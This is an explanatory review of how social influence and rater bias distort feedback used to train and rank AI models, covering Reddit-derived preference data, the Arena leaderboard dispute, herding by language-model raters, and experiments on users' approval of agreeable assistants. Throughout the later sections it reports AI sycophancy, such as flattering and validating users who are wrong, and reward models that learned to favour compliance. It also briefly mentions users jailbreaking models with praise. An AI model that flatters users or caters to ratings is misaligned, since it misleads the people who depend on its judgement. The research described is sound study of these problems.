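- In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When everyone else agreed on that answer, 37% of responses followed it. When one other person gave the right answer, only 9% did.
- In a laboratory test of information cascades by Goeree and colleagues, 77% of participants guessed wrong when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong. When 64% of earlier guesses were wrong, 57% guessed wrong.
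- Margetts and colleagues asked people to sign petitions. Displaying more than a million earlier signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised the share who signed only from 62% to 67%.

He also returned to the original Music Lab data, split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half with the independent group's ranking of the songs. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. He suggests that visible popularity helped the crowd correct itself, because early visitors had no guide to 48 unknown songs and often missed the best ones, while later visitors used the download counts to find songs worth playing.

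Van de Rijt says that the process was close to complete by the end, but this fits the first run better than the second. In the first run, where songs appeared in random order, the average correlation with the independent ranking reached 0.78 in the later half, almost the 0.79 that he calculated for people choosing without counts. In the second, where songs appeared in a ranked list, it reached only 0.66, compared with a benchmark of 0.75.

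His own experiment, one of the three that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed, ran for longer. He recruited 5,068 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them seven two-option questions on topics such as wallpaper, music, an election and a visual test. When people couldn't see others' choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. He gave that option a false lead of more than ten to one. The first 100 people to see these counts split about evenly, and the next 100 chose the less popular option a little less often. After that, majorities consistently chose the option that most people had preferred on their own, so none of the seven questions locked in to the less popular one.

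Lock-in could still happen between options closer in popularity. On these seven questions, the better option was at least 18 percentage points more popular when people chose alone, which is a wide gap by the standards of the marginal majority model. Macy and colleagues' experiment on political opinions is evidence that some crowds settle on the opposite of what their members would have chosen alone.

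Van de Rijt did observe lock-in when popularity limited what people could see. In a further version, each person was linked to two randomly chosen earlier participants and could pick only an option that one of them had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The less popular option locked in on two of the seven questions. Its support rose from 40% among people choosing alone to 54% on the question about an election, and from 31% to 55% on the one about environmental ideas.

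The dispute arises partly because the studies measure different things. Salganik and colleagues' unpredictability concerns the size of a song's market share, while van de Rijt's self-correction concerns the order of the songs. The same song could rank first in two worlds but get 5% of downloads in one and 15% in the other. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the ranked market to 100,000 plays, the simulated visitors increasingly found the better songs, and downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 plays. But market shares still differed widely between worlds, with unpredictability falling only to 0.0083, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. A correct order may be enough for a developer who uses votes only to decide which of two answers people prefer, but a developer who also uses the size of the lead would learn an exaggerated preference.

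A crowd also needs many votes to correct itself. Van de Rijt's crowds needed a hundred or more to overcome a large false lead, whereas most of the Reddit posts finished with a score of 2 or less. On a site like that, early luck can determine the final order of many items because voting stops before the crowd can correct it.

### Language models in the same market

Developers also use language models to rate replies in place of people, so it matters whether models herd too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models. They had an AI music generator write 48 new songs so that the models could not know from training which were popular. They used only the songs' titles and lyrics.

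Each simulated visitor, or agent, was a fresh run of a model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four of the 48 titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

For each model, the team ran one independent world of 1,440 agents who saw no counts. Eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each showed the counts with the titles in random order. Eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size also ranked the titles by count. In all, the experiment used 168,480 agents.

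To measure herding, the team compared each song's share of recommendations with its share in the independent world, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ (share in this world) × log(share in this world / share in the independent world)

The sum runs over all 48 songs. D is zero if the counts make no difference and grows as recommendations move away from what the agents would have chosen independently.

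On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as Music Lab's human visitors under weak influence and about four times as much under strong influence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, diverged much less than the others. Under strong influence, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people did.

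The first few agents strongly influenced which songs became popular. Hashemi and colleagues measured how closely a song's final popularity matched its share in the independent world, and how closely its popularity among later agents matched its popularity among the first 30. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| | Match with independent choices: weak / strong influence | Match with the first 30: weak / strong influence |
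|---|---|---|
| Humans in Music Lab | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.93 |

When the site did not rank the songs, human visitors followed their own tastes much more closely than they followed the first 30 visitors. Twelve of the 13 models followed the first 30 agents more closely than their own tastes, and under strong influence all 13 did. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B with ranked titles, where the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity almost perfectly (0.998) and independent choices hardly predicted it (0.118).

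The models did not reliably correct themselves either. The team used van de Rijt's comparison of earlier and later halves and found that the changes went in different directions across models and worlds, and averaged close to zero under strong influence. A longer run might still have produced some correction.

Hashemi and colleagues stress that the comparison with people is rough. Human visitors listened to recordings by real bands, chose how many to play and downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents read lyrics, always chose four songs and made recommendations to others. When the researchers let agents choose 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so at least some of the herding came from how few songs each agent could consider.

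The gap between people and models may be larger than it looks. In the independent condition, people strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, while most models chose almost evenly from the whole list. Some of the apparent human herding in the ranked market may therefore be a reluctance to scroll.

Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because they all did the same task. Models with higher scores on a general test of capability diverged less, with a correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but they found that models that herded less were not necessarily better at correcting themselves.

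If a developer shows AI raters how many votes a reply already has, many of their ratings may repeat those votes. Asking more raters would then add little information, and the developer could not count on later ratings to correct errors in the early votes. The risk is greatest with small, cheap models, which are also the most tempting to use for large numbers of ratings.

Models that saw no vote counts were very consistent. When the team split the agents in an independent world into two random halves, each song got nearly the same share in both. Keeping vote counts out of the rater's prompt would therefore remove the herding that this experiment measured. The ratings could still be inaccurate, because many runs of one model can share the same mistake.

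Models may not resist social influence any better when a question has a right answer than when they recommend songs, which is a matter of taste. Hashemi and colleagues cite a finding by Qu and colleagues that seeing other models agree on a wrong answer did more to make a model abandon a correct one than seeing them agree on the right answer did to make it fix a mistake.

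## Preference data taken from public votes

Researchers have turned votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange into preference data, which lets herding enter training data directly. Arena hides the models' names until people have voted. That removes most social proof, but voters still favour long, well-formatted and friendly answers.

### From forum scores to preference pairs

The main example is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compiled from 18 Reddit communities on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments answering the same post, with a label recording which comment Reddit users collectively preferred. The team intended the pairs for training reward models.

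A comment's score on Reddit is 1 plus its up-votes minus its down-votes. Early comments have more time to collect readers and votes, so a higher score alone does not show that a comment is better. The team therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also the later one, because longer exposure could not explain its higher score.

To see what this timing rule does, suppose that comments A and B are equally good, that one in 20 readers of each comment votes it up, and that nobody votes down. B appears first.

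| What happens | Score of B | Score of A | Entry in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has longer exposure: 1,000 people read B and 600 read A | 51 | 31 | None, because the higher-scoring comment came first |
| A has a lucky start: two extra people vote it up at once and Reddit moves it to the top, so 400 others read A and only 180 read B | 10 | 23 | "A preferred to B" |
| A has a well-known author, so one in ten readers votes it up: 500 people read B and 400 read A | 26 | 41 | "A preferred to B" |

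Without the timing rule, the first row would have produced a false preference for B. The rule does not correct for the lucky start or the author's reputation, which both produce a false preference for A. The lucky start would distort votes somewhat even if Reddit did not reorder comments, because a visible up-vote made further up-votes about a third more likely in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment.

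There is some direct evidence that position matters on Reddit. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on the site's "popular" page every two minutes for 11 months. They compared posts that had just moved up the page with similar posts that had not, and found that moving up brought more comments. The study covers posts rather than the answers below them, so it supports the second row only by analogy.

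The Stanford team suggest training on pairs where one comment scores at least twice as high as the other, since these should give a clearer signal. In their test on cooking questions, this filter, combined with a limit of five pairs per post, made the reward model more accurate on all but the most lopsided pairs. But the filter would keep the lucky comment in the table, which has 2.3 times the score of the other comment. The team also measured accuracy against other Reddit votes, so the test cannot show whether the filter removes herding.

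How much harm this does depends on whether the cause of the extra votes is reflected in the text of the post and the comments, which is the reward model's only input. If a comment got ahead because two people happened to open the page at the right moment, nothing in its text predicts that. Such accidents make the data less informative, but they mostly cancel out over many pairs and don't teach the model anything in particular. However, if the people who read new comments like confident answers or jokes, those comments will rise more often, and the model can learn to reward confidence or jokes more than the average reader would. It can also learn to reward the style of well-known authors, even though their names aren't in its input.

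SteamSHP-XL, a reward model the team trained partly on this data, picked the preferred comment in 72.8% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that success may come from predicting what gets noticed on Reddit. The team warns that herding could make their labels differ from what people would choose if they voted without seeing the score. They add that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual, because most comments cite no evidence.

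Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, which has between one and ten million entries, extended the collection to Stack Exchange, where the same objections apply. The Stanford team mention that Anthropic had also scraped Reddit for preferences, using a different method, and had not published the data.

These datasets date from a time when few public comparisons of AI replies existed. The main alternative the Stanford team lists is an Anthropic dataset of 91,000 comparisons. Forum votes were plentiful, but they were for answers written by people, which differ in many ways from the replies a developer has to choose between.

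### Blind votes on Arena

Arena opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Visitors see the names of the two models only after voting, so a voter who knows the public ranking does not know which reply came from the higher-ranked model.

Some voters try to get around this by asking the models who they are. Arena discards conversations in which a user tries to expose a model's identity, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, it has also discarded votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

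Votes are biased even when the models' names are hidden. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these chats favoured the reply on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, perhaps because the new reply fitted better with the earlier ones. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them when it calculates the ranking.

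It had used the same approach for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena uses to score whole models. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

P(left reply wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of left model − score of right model + c × z)))

z = (length of left reply − length of right reply) / (sum of both lengths)

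Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and c measures how much voters care about length. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the replies' combined length. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. If c were 1 and the two models were equally strong, the 40-token reply would win 58% of the time and the 520-token reply just over 50%.

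A statistical fit to all the votes estimates the models' scores and c together. If a model wins only as often as the length of its replies would predict, those wins do not raise its score. The full version also counts headings, lists and bold text, but length had by far the largest effect.

The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues point out that the method may overcorrect. A reply that works through a problem step by step is both longer and better, and the formula cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

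Arena later added emojis and tone to the style features it adjusts for. A language model sorted replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them for fun. These raw win rates do not prove that friendliness earned the votes, because the friendlier models may also have been better. When Arena adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

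All these corrections adjust the ranking but leave the votes unchanged. Developers who train a reward model on the votes therefore have to correct for length and cheerfulness themselves, or the model will learn to reward them. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that reward models, like people, favour lists, bold text and emojis, and that adding less than 1% of biased data can significantly bias a reward model toward such formats.

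### The 2025 dispute over the leaderboard

In early April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they thought it was worse than some models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the released version to the site.

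Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on the site in the month before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Developers could see how each variant scored, release the best and withdraw the rest without publishing their scores.

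Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because a score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

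Arena's operators replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. They were right, but noise also makes picking the best score misleading. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

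New votes remove the luck but not any real advantage a variant has in pleasing Arena's voters. If one variant is chattier than the others and voters like that, it will keep its lead however many people vote. Arena's operators consider this a benefit, since the site helps developers find their best model. Whether they are right depends on how well the votes reflect what people need from an assistant. Choosing among 27 variants by votes also optimizes for voters' preferences, even if the developer never trains on the votes.

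Developers also receive data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. They also estimated that 29.7% had gone to 83 models with downloadable weights and 8.9% to fully open-source models, which they counted separately, for a total of 38.6% to open models. Arena took the researchers to be claiming that open models' share was 8.8%, and replied that it was 40.9%.

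To test whether such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and that a language model, not people, judges the answers. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer can train a model to do well on Arena-style questions without improving it much elsewhere. Some of the gain may come from practice on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, rather than from learning their tastes.

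Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and Arena was defending its main product. Willison criticized Arena's first response for ignoring the complaint that developers could pick their best score and hide the others.

### Arena in 2026

Arena has adopted part of what its critics asked for. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes predate the model's release, and it removes the mark once enough new votes arrive. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model offered on the site shortly before release to be identical to the one the developer then publishes. That rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

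Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit of perhaps three private variants per developer and for the publication of every score, but the policy includes neither. Developers may still test several unnamed variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena still reports those results only to the developer. It also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. An earlier announcement to LMArena's users said that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained".

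In July 2026, Arena published a check on how well the votes track accuracy. It took replies from about 130,000 text comparisons, extracted 1.3 million claims verifiable online, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims were true. Models that did better in the votes were only slightly more accurate on average, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated.

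According to Arena, voters miss many errors because checking facts takes time, and a long reply full of facts can look thorough even when some of them are wrong. Voters do not necessarily ignore the errors they notice. A model can score well on accuracy by refusing to say anything useful. Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%, but the default ranking still leaves accuracy out.

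The same month, Arena began using its votes to train a reward model. The system, AutoEval, learned from millions of comparisons. Arena uses it to rank new models before enough people have voted. Arena trained one version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from real votes.

That result measures only agreement with voters, so if they miss a false claim or prefer a cheerful tone, an accurate prediction of their votes will repeat the mistake or preference. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a live test. A developer who did this could choose among far more variants than human voters could compare, which would greatly increase the optimization pressure from the same votes.

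### Public reactions to AI output

Arena's text voters don't see other people's votes before casting their own, but its video voting was once more public. Arena collected video votes on Discord, a chat platform, where other members could see a user's prompt and the resulting videos and vote on them too. The models' names appeared after two votes, so Arena counted only the votes cast before then. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

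Likes on a chatbot's public posts would be more prone to herding. When xAI's chatbot Grok answers someone on the social network X, other users see the number of likes below the reply. A developer who trained on those likes would face the same problems as the Stanford team with Reddit scores. Dividing the likes by the number of views would correct for how many people saw each reply, but viewers would still have seen the count before deciding whether to like the reply.

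App-store ratings are also public, and a person who leaves one can usually see the current average. But they would be of little use as preference data, because a star rating covers the whole app and does not identify the replies that led to it.

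## What private feedback records: chat logs and rating experiments

Private feedback is free of herding, but who gives it and their preference for agreement can still distort it. Logs of real conversations show what users did, but not how the same person would have reacted to a different reply. Researchers can fill that gap with experiments that randomly assign people to an agreeable or a critical assistant.

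### What users write back

Two public collections of conversations supply much of the evidence from logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models. WildChat is closer to everyday use because its conversations come from a free chatbot, whose users agreed to share them.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 of these conversations by hand. They marked each user message after the first as praise, a complaint or neither. Complaints included telling the model it was wrong, telling it how to fix the mistake, rephrasing the request, and asking for something the reply had left out. Users complained often but rarely gave praise. In 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback.

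In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found much less feedback in the same collection. They used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and 82% were labelled neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The results probably differ because the two teams define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a request for a missing detail as a complaint, while Peng and colleagues may treat it as an ordinary continuation of the conversation. Both teams found that users hardly ever praise a reply in words.

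Users give little praise, and it does not always go to good replies. Liu and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find 1,000 requests in each collection that led to praise and 1,000 that led to complaints, and compared them with 1,000 random ones. The requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive language. The team read them and found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and used praise to coax it further. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, which fits users thanking the model for a good answer to a demanding question. A reward model trained on both collections would be given the same words of thanks in each case.

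These differences are small and based on unreliable labels. When the classifier had to choose between praise, complaint and neither, it matched the hand labels on only 55% of messages. Refusals explain little of the complaining, because the models refused fewer than 3% of requests, and about as often before praise as before complaints.

A few misleading complaints can still badly distort a reward model. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on about 186,000 WildChat replies, labelled according to how the user had responded. In about 572 of these, or 0.3%, the user had objected when the model rightly refused a request. After they corrected these labels, their smaller reward model preferred a refusal in 90.4% of the test cases where refusing was right, compared with only 28.5% without the correction. The uncorrected model scored higher on harmless requests, where helping was right (97%,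 compared with 72% after the correction), so it had learned to favour compliance whatever the request. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because leaving out a second cleaning step as well raised the refusal score from 28.5% to 39.7%.

Researchers also disagree about how much a model can learn from complaints. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model rated the version written with the complaint higher in only 19% of cases, or 48% when it was also given the complaint. Training on such rewrites improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. The team concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

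Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the AI judges are at fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and made four faulty versions of each, using a different kind of mistake each time, for a total of 2,000. One kind left out a crucial detail so that, for example, a command meant to delete inactive accounts from a database would delete every account. A language model then wrote complaints about the mistakes. A large model and a small one each tried to repair the answers, with and without the complaint. The team repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from chat logs.

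| Faulty replies | Model making the repair | Repaired without the complaint | Repaired with the complaint | Judge preferred the repaired reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted mistakes | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only the cases in which the model fixed the problem when given the complaint and failed to fix it otherwise. A strong AI judge was given the question and both replies, but not the complaint, and it often preferred the reply that still had the problem. This would explain why Liu and colleagues' comparison made complaints look so unhelpful.

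The results for planted mistakes are convincing because the team knew what was wrong with each answer, but the results for real complaints are weaker. The team used a model to judge whether the new reply had dealt with the user's objection, and on real complaints its judgments agreed only slightly with those of human checkers. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted mistakes. The check also counts a reply as dealing with the objection if it gives in to a user who is wrong, such as one who insists that antibiotics cure colds.

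Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out all praise and about half of the real complaints, mainly those that reflected one user's wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. Their results therefore support learning from complaints that explain what went wrong, unlike thumbs ratings, which come with no explanation.

### Who clicks

Even if every click is sincere, the total can favour the worse reply. Suppose an assistant can answer a question honestly or with flattery. The honest reply pleases 80% of users and the flattering one pleases 60%. Of the users who are pleased, 1% click thumbs up after the honest reply and 2% after the flattering one, perhaps because a compliment makes people want to return it. These numbers are invented, but they show how selection of raters works. For every 10,000 users who see each reply:

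honest reply: 10,000 × 0.80 × 0.01 = 80 clicks

flattering reply: 10,000 × 0.60 × 0.02 = 120 clicks

The flattering reply gets 50% more clicks, although fewer people liked it. A reward model that predicts clicks would learn probabilities of 1.2% for the flattering reply and 0.8% for the other, and would score the flattering reply about 0.4 points higher. Since the flattering reply pleases 60% of users and the other pleases 80%, flattery scores higher whenever the users it pleases are more than 80/60, or about 1.33, times as likely to click as those pleased by the other reply.

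Counting thumbs down as well may or may not correct this. If 1% of displeased users click thumbs down, the honest reply gets 20 thumbs down and the flattering one gets 40. The honest reply then has a higher share of positive ratings, 80% compared with 75%. But some users will dislike the honest reply because it told them they were wrong, and they may be more likely to click thumbs down. If 3% of all users displeased with the honest reply do so, it gets 60 thumbs down and its positive share falls to 57%.

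To measure these rates directly, researchers would have to ask for the opinions of users who did not click. Users give Meta's hearts so rarely that nearly all of those opinions remain unknown.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude give some indirect evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. They used a classifier to find conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the assistant make a personal decision for them. In all three groups, a larger share of ratings were positive than in the data as a whole. In a related analysis of ordinary Claude conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common reason a conversation risked leading the user to false beliefs.

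This does not prove that users rewarded the validation, because the study compared different conversations with different people. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. People who come to an assistant for comfort may rate more generously than people trying to fix a spreadsheet. The team found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes that explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

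The mix of raters can also change over time. The share of rated conversations that the classifier flagged rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the model, its users or the kind of user who gives ratings had changed. They suggest that better models may make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer users click to report failures and personal conversations make up more of the rated conversations. A developer could mistake this for a change in what users want.

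The team also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such risky replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the reward model choose among the answers. Giving it more replies to choose from made little difference to how likely it was to choose a risky one, so it neither reproduced the preference found in the raw thumbs nor counteracted it.

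### Do people rate agreement higher?

In an early study of Anthropic's preference data, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. But existing data cannot fully separate the effect of agreement from the effects of other differences between two replies.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026; preprint 2025). In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply about it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The team randomly assigned participants to replies that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

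Participants rated the endorsing replies higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the source of those replies more. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. This had no reliable effect on the quality ratings, so friendly wording does not seem to explain the higher ratings.

Comparing only endorsement with disapproval leaves out the many replies that do neither. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because, when they tried one, participants often took neutral replies as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one, which questioned the user's views. In one of their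 experiments, 500 people talked briefly with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, unlabeled and in random order, and then chose which they would most like to continue with.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A separate experiment with 391 people found a similar split. Participants rated the sycophantic assistant 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued. The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07 and could easily have been due to chance. A developer could not tell from a thumbs up which of these qualities a user was rewarding.

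Assistants on the market already agree with users a lot, so developers also need to know whether more agreement would win more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each final decision, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model: the ordinary model, two versions instructed to be more sycophantic, and an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful.

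| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing replies compared with disapproving ones | Quality ratings 9–15% higher; 13% higher willingness to use the source again |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Choice between sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective version compared with the ordinary model | Lower by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, out of 5 |
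| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic versions compared with the ordinary model | No reliable difference on any of the three |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot compared with the ordinary one | Lower by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment, out of 5; demand for using it again 1.5 percentage points lower |

These results are consistent with each other if approval rises as an assistant moves from criticism to support, then levels off at about the amount of agreement people get from current models. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Extra sycophancy also lowered ratings very little. On the usefulness scale, participants' preference for GPT-5.2 over the older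 GPT-4o was nearly three times as large as that drop.

On this evidence, a developer who relied on user ratings would have little reason to make a typical assistant more flattering, but would get lower ratings for making it more candid. In separate tests, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user push each version towards a wrong answer. The objective version, which people liked least, still gave the right answer at the end in 81.9% of cases, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

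It is not certain that people disliked the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, and the ratings came from discussions of opinions rather than from the factual tests. In their other trial, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the extra candour did not make the final emails measurably better.

People also respond differently to different kinds of flattery, which may be why adding more of it stops helping. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. In two sets of results, people who found a chatbot more fawning tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), and people who found it more excited tended to trust it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Public comment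 is also mixed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 9.5% of the online discussions it covers expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, while 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour.

In all these experiments, every participant was asked for a rating, but product feedback comes only from people who choose to click. Two assistants could therefore have the same average approval while the less flattering one gets fewer thumbs up, as in the invented example above.

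### How a reply changes the person who rates it

Users rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who received endorsing replies felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the two imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologize or try to repair the relationship. When they wrote a message to the other person, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproving replies.

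Participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user who means to reward impartial advice can therefore reward agreement instead, because the reply has made them more confident that they were right.

It is unclear how much of this shift comes from the sycophancy. The study had no neutral condition, so some of the shift may have come from the disapproving replies, which could have persuaded people that they were at fault. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 1,099 people, comparing their sycophantic assistant with their neutral one. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

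Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot can move people away from their first inclination. They recorded which way each participant leaned before the chat, then measured how far apart the final decisions of the two camps were. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the camps closer by 0.22 standard deviations, despite its one-sided arguments. It also made answers more accurate on questions that had a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot brought the camps together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chat. The team had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected chatbots to drive the camps apart.

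This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user has not thought of. That may matter more when people are choosing investments than when they are defending their conduct in a quarrel, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or pride is at stake. Their results also give anyone who relies on ratings a reason for caution, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised participants' certainty more than the ordinary one did but seemed to improve their accuracy less.

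Repeated use of an assistant may affect users' ratings more than any single reply does. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with a biased AI system made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was larger than when people interacted with one another, partly because AI systems exaggerate biases and partly because of how people perceive AI systems. If the same happens with assistants, users will gradually adopt the slant of the model they are rating and be less likely to mark it down.

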